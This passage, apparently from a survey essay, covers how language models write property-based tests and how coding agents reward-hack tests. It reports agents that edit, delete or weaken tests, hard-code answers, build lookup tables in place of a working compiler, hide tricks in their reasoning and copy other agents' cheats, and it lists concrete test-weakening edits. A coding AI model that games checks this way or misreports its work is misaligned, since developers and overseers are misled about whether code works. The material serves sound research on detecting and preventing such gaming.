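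Newer models write property-based tests well enough to find faults that ordinary tests miss. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for two collections of short problems. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property-based test written by a model. On one of the collections, MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a larger private set of tests still failed a property-based test.

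Models might write easier tests for their own code, which would make these failure rates too low, or their tests might reflect only one model's interpretation of the task. Holloway and colleagues checked for this with a round robin, in which different models take turns writing the properties. They concluded that the failure rates did not come from a model's bias towards its own code. This is compatible with Konstantinou and colleagues' result, which came from changing what the model could see rather than which model wrote the tests. However, a round robin can't reveal a misreading that all the models share.

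A failed property may also mean that the property is wrong. Holloway and colleagues examined failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Anyone who trusted those solutions would have dismissed these failures as false alarms. The 26% doesn't show how many of the other failures came from faults in the models' programs and how many from mistaken properties, so the headline rates are best read as upper limits on the share of programs these properties showed to be wrong.

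False alarms were common enough to matter in a smaller experiment by Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), reported in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote property-based tests and example tests for 16 short functions. The researchers discarded 7 of the 146 property-based tests (5%) and 48 of the 468 example tests (10%) because the tests themselves were wrong. The property-based tests were wrong about half as often, perhaps because a rule doesn't require the model to work out an exact answer. But the seven wrong ones affected five of the 16 functions, so if the researchers had kept them, almost a third of the functions could have failed a test even if their code was correct. On the much larger programs that Naziri and colleagues tested, most of the sampled failures were false alarms.

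### Edge cases that the tests reach

Tanaka and colleagues mainly wanted to know which edge cases each kind of test reaches. They started with the standard solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Twenty-one of these solutions fail on a much larger set of tests, and the researchers dropped five of them because their tasks were ambiguous. The tested code therefore came from the benchmark itself, although models also make this kind of mistake.

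Property-based tests and example tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faults. Nine were the same, so together they exposed 13. The faults that only one kind of test found show how much depended on the choice of inputs:

| Function | Fault | Found by | Why the other tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes Fibonacci numbers | Far too slow for large inputs | Properties, with inputs up to 100 | The examples stopped at 35 |
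| Checks whether a dictionary's keys are all in the same case | Ignores keys after the second | Properties, with varied dictionaries | No example had the right combination of keys |
| Replaces spaces with underscores | Returns one underscore for two trailing spaces | Examples | The generator never produced such a string |
| Returns one value if n is prime and another if not | Treats zero and negative numbers as prime | Examples | The generator allowed only n ≥ 1 |

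In the last row, the model probably designed the generator around primes and so left out the numbers that the code handled wrongly. Jing and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale, with agents often discarding the inputs that would have exposed a planted fault. Example tests are a useful supplement because a model asked for edge cases tends to list zero and negative numbers.

Neither kind of test found the remaining three faults. Two appeared only with very large numbers, and the tests went no higher than 1,024. With just 16 functions, the tie between the two kinds of test could easily be due to chance, but the result does suggest that using both is worthwhile. Running both took little time here, as the property-based tests averaged 2.5 seconds and the example tests one second.

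### Sending failures back to the author

A failed property can do more than lead to a rejection, because the author model can use it to repair the code. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, built a system of this kind with two roles, a generator that writes the code and a tester that checks it:

1. The generator writes a program from the task description.
2. The tester proposes five properties, also from the description, and discards any that contradict the examples supplied with the task.
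3. The tester writes 64 inputs and runs the program on them with the properties built in as checks.
4. If a property fails, the tester picks the shortest failing input and sends it back with the program's output and the broken property.
5. The generator revises the program. The cycle repeats up to five times.

He and colleagues judged the final programs by hidden tests, so the gains don't just come from code fitting the tester's properties. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B solved 64.4% unaided and 76.5% with the full system. Much of that gain came from having several attempts, since a simpler method that feeds back the results of running the code, also limited to five attempts, reached 73.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system raised the score from 63.1% to 75.5%, while the best rival method reached 72.8%.

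He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Feedback to the generator | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A failing example | 64.4% |
| The shortest failing example | 67.2% |
| The same, with a property that the program broke | 68.5% |
| The same, after discarding properties that contradict the supplied examples | 71.6% |
| The same, repeated for up to five rounds | 76.5% |

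The properties added only 1.3 percentage points before the tester filtered out the bad ones, and filtering added another 3.1. A few checked examples can therefore make a model's properties much more useful. The short counterexample helped more than the unfiltered properties did. Shrinking seems to help models as it helps people, by removing details unrelated to the fault.

The properties were far from complete. Before any repairs, 25.3% of the programs gave a wrong answer without crashing. With the properties built in, about half of these failed a check, but the rest, 12.6% of all programs, still gave a wrong answer with no warning. An agent's code may therefore pass all of its tester's properties and still have many faults.

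This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 63 but wrote a property that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones for 87. On the 34 hardest, it solved 11 and wrote such a property for 26. He et al. argue from these results that checking is easier than solving, which would let a model catch mistakes it can't avoid making. They may be right, but a property that separates a few sample solutions can still accept other incorrect programs.

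They also claim to break a "cycle of self-deception", in which the tests repeat the code's mistakes. Replacing the tester with a model from another family barely changed the score, which was 76.1% with Qwen3-30B and 74.9% with Qwen2.5-Coder. If shared misreadings had been the main obstacle, an outside tester should have raised the score. But both replacements were weaker programmers than the model they replaced, which could have cancelled out any benefit from independence. It is clearer that a tester can be useful even if it solves only half as many problems as the model writing the code.

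Salesforce reports that on its VIBEPASS benchmark, giving a model a concrete failing test did not reliably make the bug easier to fix. He et al. did find a benefit on hard LiveCodeBench problems, where one repair attempt raised the share solved from 28.1% to 32.0% with a failing example, and to 36.2% when the message presented the same failure as a broken property.

### Twenty-six instructions for one program

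Most of these experiments used small, self-contained problems. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment with a much larger task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust. Luu compared 26 versions of the request. One had no extra instructions, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use Lean 4". Another four conditions supplied a skill, which is a file of advice that the agent can choose to read.

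Each condition ran 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

Naming a technique in the prompt seldom helped, and agents with no extra instructions scored well above average. Agents told to "Make no mistakes", an instruction Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher still. They behaved no differently, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. At very high effort, property-based testing and fuzzing did slightly better on average than formal methods, while results at medium effort were mixed.

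Results varied even among property-based testing libraries. Agents told to use Proptest did well above average, and so did agents told only to use property-based testing, all of whom chose Proptest. Agents told to use QuickCheck or Hegel, a library based on Hypothesis, did worse than average. The difference is hard to attribute to the libraries themselves. Proptest's shrinking sometimes helped, but the agents wrote mostly poor properties whichever library they used.

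Luu's reading of what the agents did is more informative than the ranking:

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Use QuickCheck | 63 runs checked only one property |
| Use fuzzing | 10 runs generated structured inputs, and about half of these found real bugs |
| Use differential testing (compare two implementations) | 135 runs compared something, but none wrote two full implementations |
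| Audit the code first | 152 runs did an audit, often repeating the mistake already in the code |

Most of the fuzzing runs fed the decoder random bytes or randomly changed valid files. Almost none of these inputs were valid Zstd, so the decoder rejected them and its core decompression code hardly ran. The few agents that built structured inputs avoided this problem. When agents used formal tools, they mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs, and some of the proofs were vacuous. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in model-written properties, which they say can "provide a false sense of security".

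Zstd requires a decoder to read certain streams of bits in the reverse of the order in which the encoder wrote them. Agents often got this wrong and then tested their code on a stream that reads the same in both directions, so the test passed. In one run, the agent had named the bit order as a risk, derived the result separately and audited the code, and it still failed for this reason. A round-trip property can also miss this kind of bug, because if an encoder and decoder share a mistake about the format, the data can come back intact even though no other Zstd program could read the compressed file.

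In differential testing, agents usually wrote the same thing twice and put the same bug in both versions, so the comparison didn't guard against shared mistakes as it should. Starting a separate agent didn't clearly help either. The 42 audit runs in which the agent handed the audit to another agent did worse than the rest, though Luu notes that the agents may have asked for help precisely when the code had problems.

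Test-driven development, where tests are written before the code, also did worse than average. This seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that tests written without sight of the code catch more faults. However, they measured only whether tests detected a fault, while Luu measured whether the finished program was correct. Luu's agents also worked in a single conversation and wrote many small tests that avoided the difficult cases. Hiding the code removes a source of mistakes but also a source of good test ideas, since someone who has seen the code may know better where it is likely to break.

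A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest. In it, Luu told agents to list the likely mistakes before coding and to choose checks on which the right and wrong versions would give different answers, and recommended asymmetric examples and random inputs that reach interesting parts of the code. Some of the skill's lead may be luck, since there were 30 conditions. Agents also almost never followed its advice to rework risky parts in a fresh context. By contrast, Hegel's official skill, which exceeds 20,000 tokens with its reference guide, raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort without making the programs more correct.

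The instructions that helped Claude Opus 4.8 so much in the experiment by Jing and colleagues also specified what to cover. But in that experiment the model searched for faults in existing libraries, while Luu's agents had to write the program as well.

Luu's experiment covers one model and one program, and Zstd involves unusually intricate work with individual bits. Luu mentions a second task based on the email protocol IMAP, where test-driven development also did badly, but gives few details. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may use these techniques better. The experiment also tested a single request with no follow-up, which isn't how a careful developer would work.

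### What a person can add

In JUXT's account of the Antithesis talk, the speaker argued that people who know a system deeply are best placed to write its properties, but also showed that models can write useful ones. Antithesis sells testing tools, and none of the experiments above compared human-written properties with model-written ones. The main argument for having people write properties is that they know things the task description leaves out, such as whether an approximate answer is acceptable.

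A person doesn't have to write all the test code. Luu has found that agents add reasonable tests once someone has helped them set up a good structure, and that a few sentences of correction after the first attempt often help a lot. The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu of a similar experience with snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. On one project, agents would say they were writing snapshot tests and then write ordinary unit tests. On another, Brandon got reasonable end-to-end tests by moving the tests into a separate package and telling the agents to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface.

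Programmers in an earlier experiment recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions they were shown, so reviewing a model's finished tests is a less dependable way to contribute. A person's time may be better spent stating the most important requirements and working out a few correct examples by hand. A second model can turn the requirements into properties, and the examples can filter out incorrect properties, as they did for He and colleagues.

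## How coding agents pass tests without doing the task

Most of the faults described so far were honest mistakes. Wrong code can also pass tests because of reward hacking, which predates coding agents. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes how GenProg, a program that evolves code by variation and selection, once passed a sorting task by returning an empty list, because the check required only that the output be in order.

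### Forms of reward hacking

Suppose the task is to add sorting to a program that keeps records of people. An agent could pass the tests without doing the task properly in several ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | The code recognises the lists used in the tests and returns stored answers |
| Changing the tests or their surroundings | The agent edits an expected answer, or alters the program that runs the tests so that it reports failures as passes |
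| Finding the answer elsewhere | The agent copies the developers' own solution from the project's history or the web |
| Building parts that don't work together | Sorting by name works and so does filtering by age, but sorting a filtered list fails |

Copying a solution can produce correct code, so a developer who only wants the bug fixed may not mind. But it defeats the purpose of a benchmark or training exercise, where the agent is supposed to work out the fix. The last form is also different, because the agent may have broken no rule while writing the parts.

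In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team classifies shortcuts by where they come from. Static-environment leakage means that the agent's surroundings already contain the shortcut, such as a test file it can edit. Policy-dependent shortcut access means that the agent goes looking for information beyond ordinary debugging. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model being trained.) The team had an automated reviewer go through recorded runs in which its model Qwen-Turbo tried to fix issues from GitHub:

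| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs with it that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Static-environment leakage** | | |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| **Policy-dependent shortcut access** | | |
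| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The pass rate across all runs was 60.0%, and only the two behaviours in the second group were associated with a higher rate. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, which probably blocked some of the other methods. The first group of behaviours could still have helped despite the low pass rates, because agents may tamper mainly on tasks they can't solve, where they would otherwise have passed even less often.

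The percentages also measure suspicious behaviour rather than proven cheating, since developers sometimes have good reasons to search a project's history. The classification is still useful because someone setting up a check can remove much of the first group in advance, but can detect the second only by watching what the agent does.

### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

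- **One-off:** one expected result is wrong. A test might require that sorting `[3, 1, 2]` give `[1, 2, 4]`.
- **Conflicting:** the tests contain both the right result and a wrong one for the same input.

Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the task description. Code that follows the description fails these tests, so every pass is a violation. For SWE-bench, they kept an altered test only if both the developers' fix and the original code without the fix failed it. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

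GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off LiveCodeBench tasks it passed only 2.9%. Agents worked on those tasks without tools, so the rate may be lower partly because they had fewer opportunities to pass the tests without doing the task.

Zhong and colleagues had a model classify the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. It classified more than 79% of those by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder as test edits. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They edited tests, special-cased inputs, returned objects that count as equal to anything, and kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could produce two different answers. Making the test files read-only would stop only the first of these four methods.

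Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with looser wording and 1% with the strictest, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the run by flagging the task for a person lowered it further, to 9%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have cheated largely because it had no other way to finish, although the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

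Gabor and colleagues object that many of these "cheats" consisted of correcting a wrong test, which a developer might welcome. This is a fair point about the agents' motives, but the agents were clearly told not to edit the tests, and once an agent rewrites a test without permission, passing it is little evidence that the code works. A more serious limitation is that the models all date from 2025 and agents in ordinary work mostly face tasks they can solve honestly.

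### Cheating on solvable problems

*EvilGenie* covers that more ordinary case. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave the agent a folder containing the problem, an empty solution file, the test cases and the program that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could view, edit and run everything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

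They tested three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems whose tests matched the description, the results were:

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers to test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
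| Modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Clear cheating was rare, at one to three cases per agent. Claude Code's shortcuts are harder to classify. In one kind, the program tried every possibility for small inputs and returned a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it could be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept the code, because the program is wrong and may still pass the tests. Gemini CLI deleted test files only after its correct code had passed the tests, probably because it had learned to tidy up in training.

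On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained a mistake. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast is consistent with ImpossibleBench, which found that agents cheat much more when they can't pass a test honestly. A faulty test therefore encourages the agent to write bad code, in addition to rejecting good code.

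Gabor and colleagues also compared three ways of detecting cheating:

- **Held-out tests** flag a solution that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one.
- **Edit detection** flags any change to the test files.
- **A model judge** reads the problem and the final solution and classifies the approach.

People then reviewed the flagged solutions. The model judge did best: on the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and caught all the cheating the researchers knew of, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little. In three cases, Claude Code's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results could not flag them.

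Held-out tests are still worth keeping because they can expose honest mistakes, which the judge wasn't asked to find but which matter to anyone accepting the code. The held-out tests were also chosen at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so a shortcut that exploited a pattern in one set was likely to work on the other. The judge's accuracy may not carry over to larger programs. On ImpossibleBench, model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. The judge's measured accuracy is also uncertain, because there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating among the 308 Codex and Claude Code solutions, and reviewers only spot-checked the solutions that nothing had flagged.

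*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line and coding tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one, without relying on a judge. The program can't detect agents that cheat in other ways.

### Parts that pass separately but fail together

Contest problems need only short programs, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 whole systems from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel.

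Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features as a user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joins them, groups the rows and then filters the groups. The specification says that users will combine the features, and the reference version passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

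Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between the two. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's lines of code. On that trend, doubling the size adds about 8 points, and going from the JSON parser to the kernel adds about 50. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, where nobody is likely to read all the code.

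The most blatant case came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting compiler looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program managing the run, develops whichever version scores highest on the visible tests, so it selected the table over the compiler. A developer who lets an agent make several attempts and keeps the one that passes the most tests applies the same rule.

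Most of the gaps came from less obvious failures. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns existed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

### How much of the gap is honest failure

Zhao and colleagues are right that a correct program would pass both sets of tests, but their conclusion that any gap reflects gaming doesn't follow. A program can also fail only the complicated tests because they are harder.

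Several of Zhao and colleagues' results support this objection. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, while missed edge cases and features that didn't work together were common. They also say the agent in the database example was not deliberately cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the models were struggling. When they added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points and several others barely changed. Agents apparently needed only better tests for the database task, while the other tasks were probably too hard for them. The database figures are also rough, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points.

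The clearest evidence comes from a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision for a different project. Nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from accepting invalid programs. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects such programs, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected no invalid ones would lose about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the compiler's original tests, which contained only valid programs. That explains the omission well, but human programmers also often leave out features that no test covers.

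Failures on hidden tests can be a mix of honest and dishonest attempts, and EvilGenie gives a rough idea of the proportions. On its clear problems, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged that two were reward hacks, three were shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

SpecBench's gap is therefore best read as measuring how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the code, whatever the reason. Someone deciding whether to accept the code needs to know this. The gap is a poor measure of how often agents cheat. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good code, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

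### Rates among current models

The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
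| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover what Gray Swan calls "ordinary tasks", so these are not rates for coding alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and deleted a large file that another team was using without reporting it. This is software work, but it involves no tests and hardly any programming. Besides tampering with a scorer, the rates also include crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. A team choosing a coding agent can take the ranking as a hint about general conduct, but the averages don't show how often a model writes code that only appears to work.

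Small differences in the ranking may mean little. Faisal puts the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, at 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for others to check what counted as cheating.

A low rate of cheating in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a rule nearly identical to the one many real projects use, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

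When Gabor and colleagues extended their tests to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they found no clear trend in cheating over time across developers. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less with each generation. But they also solved more of the problems, so there was less to gain by cheating, and Gabor and colleagues warn that the models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

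Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints by users about misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, 1.2% as tampering with tests and 43.4% as doing more than the user asked. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents cheat, and users are unlikely to report cheating they haven't noticed.

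### How training on tests can encourage cheating

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, with passing tests as the reward. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem. The training program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely in future and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve. If all eight are honest, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. If one cheats and passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so Aᵢ is about +2.6 for the cheating attempt and −0.4 for each honest one. On an easier problem where four honest attempts pass along with the cheating one, Aᵢ is about +0.8 for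 all five. Training therefore reinforces a cheating attempt most strongly on hard problems.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used this method on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models trained for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult contest problems. An ordinary test program determined the reward, and three known tricks could make it report a false pass. A stricter program ran the same tests but blocked those tricks, and its results did not affect the reward.

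In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the tricks. Passes on the ordinary program rose during training, while passes on the strict one stayed near zero. Some instructions forbade the tricks, which delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it. In another version, the instructions didn't mention cheating, and the models had only read documents about the testing environment earlier in training. All four models still learned to cheat. Two almost always concealed the trick in their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate, and the other two did so about 30% of the time, so someone reading an agent's explanation would miss many of these cases.

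The models were small and the problems hard for them, which left few honest passes to reinforce. The Qwen Team found a similar effect in a more realistic setting, training Qwen-Turbo to fix issues in real projects. One copy earned its reward from tests alone. For the other, a monitor checked each run for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. On three versions of SWE-bench, the trained models scored as follows on average:

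| Training reward | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The first model passed the tests more often than the second, but two-fifths of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. Without those passes, it solved far fewer issues than the second. Its unflagged passes also fell sharply late in training, while its overall pass rate could stay high.

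The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat. The monitor used in the second model's training also measured its cheating, so any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass. The first model might also have solved some of the flagged issues honestly if the shortcut had not been available.

Repeated selection can have a similar effect without any training. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was each program's speed when run on its own, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model that used the program. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap presumably came from legitimate optimisations that didn't carry over to the whole model, but the additional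 steps mostly improved the visible score rather than training speed.

### Copying another agent's cheat

An agent that has not learned to cheat in training may learn to do so from other agents' code. Hu and colleagues showed other models ten solutions to other problems from one of their trained models, all of which had passed the ordinary test program. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The ten solutions cheated using a test configuration file, which looks like a normal part of a project. A cruder trick that ended the test run early spread much less.

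In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On new problems with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. A team that finds a cheat should therefore reject the change and also remove the cheat from any code or notes that other agents will read.

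## Making properties and invariants hard to game

Most of the cheating described so far involved example tests, whose inputs and expected answers an agent can often read. Memorised answers are much less useful against a property-based test, because it generates inputs the agent hasn't seen. But an agent can still exploit a property that is too weak, and if it can edit the test, it can weaken the property itself.

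### Memorised answers and fresh inputs

Suppose an agent has seen the example test on `[3, 1, 2]` and writes this function:

```python
def stored_sort(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3]}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), xs)
```

Suppose a sorting function returns a stored answer for `[3, 1, 2]` and returns every other list unchanged. It passes the example test and satisfies the same-elements property on every list, but it fails the order property on any other unsorted list. Five different numbers can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and only one of these is ascending, so the function passes on a randomly ordered list of five with probability 1/120. The chance that it passes on ten such lists is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰.

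Storing more answers barely helps. If each of the five numbers can take 1,000 values, there are 10¹⁵ possible lists, and a table of a million answers covers only one in a billion, so the easiest way to pass is to sort the list. Very short lists offer little protection, though, because an empty or one-element list is always in order and two different numbers are in order half the time.

The inputs also have to be unpredictable. A test that starts its random number generator from a fixed seed uses the same inputs on every run, so it is effectively a large set of example tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch that recognised a test's seeds and returned answers from a table.

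### What still gets past a weak check

GenProg could pass a sorting test by returning an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that people had written the tests with human programmers in mind. A person fixing a sorting function was unlikely to make it return an empty list, so nobody had written a test to rule that out.

A poor input generator can leave a similar gap. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. A test compares each program's output with a reference program's on random inputs. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the test drew all its inputs from between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the dimensions used in the test. The program passed, with a reported speed 374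 times the reference's.

The program ran a correct version for other dimensions, so testing more sizes would not have caught the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions but multiplied the values by 3, 0.01 and −1. The new inputs affected results on 14% of the benchmark's problems, although some of those failures came from numerical errors rather than shortcuts.

Code can also produce the right output without doing the task. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to copy the reference program it was supposed to improve on, or to fall back on it when its own code failed. The researchers responded by giving no reward to any program that contained `try`, `except`, `pass` or certain library names, which also penalises legitimate uses of them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists further tricks, such as running a new program and ignoring its result. Checking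 the output's properties can't detect any of these tricks, so the checks also have to cover how the code works.

If the agent can edit the test, it can create its own gap. Any of these small changes to `test_my_sort` would do:

| Change to the test | What the test then misses |
|---|---|
| Compare `set(ys)` with `set(original)` instead of using `Counter` | Lost repeats |
| Add `unique=True` to the generator | Any fault that needs a repeated element |
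| Add `assume(xs == sorted(xs))` | A function that returns its input unchanged |
| Set `max_examples=1` | Almost everything |

All four could pass for honest attempts to repair a test or speed it up.

### Experiments that rewarded models for satisfying properties

No published experiment appears to have compared coding agents trained on property-based tests with agents trained on example tests for the same tasks. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether properties are harder to game, but three experiments from 2026 come close to testing this.

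In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 little-known Python libraries. A program earned the full execution reward if it passed property-based tests generated automatically, mostly from the declared types of the library's functions. Among passing programs, outputs matched the reference outputs for 95.4% of those that made a single library call, but for only 76.6% of full programs.

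The properties were easy to satisfy. One test filters a three-row table and requires only that the result have no more than three rows, so code that did no filtering would pass. Still, the model showed little sign of having learned to exploit them. When Kadam switched to tasks from the libraries' tutorials and scored the models against reference outputs, the trained model's success rate fell from 61.4% to 51.8%. The untrained model's fell from 28.5% to 21.4%, a larger proportional drop. If training had mainly taught the model to game the properties, the trained model's score should have fallen further.

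*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) found clearer evidence in favour of properties, though on logic puzzles rather than code. The model had to infer a rule from labelled examples, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple check tested the rule on the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter check renamed the trains first. It relied on a metamorphic property, that changing the names shouldn't affect whether the rule works.

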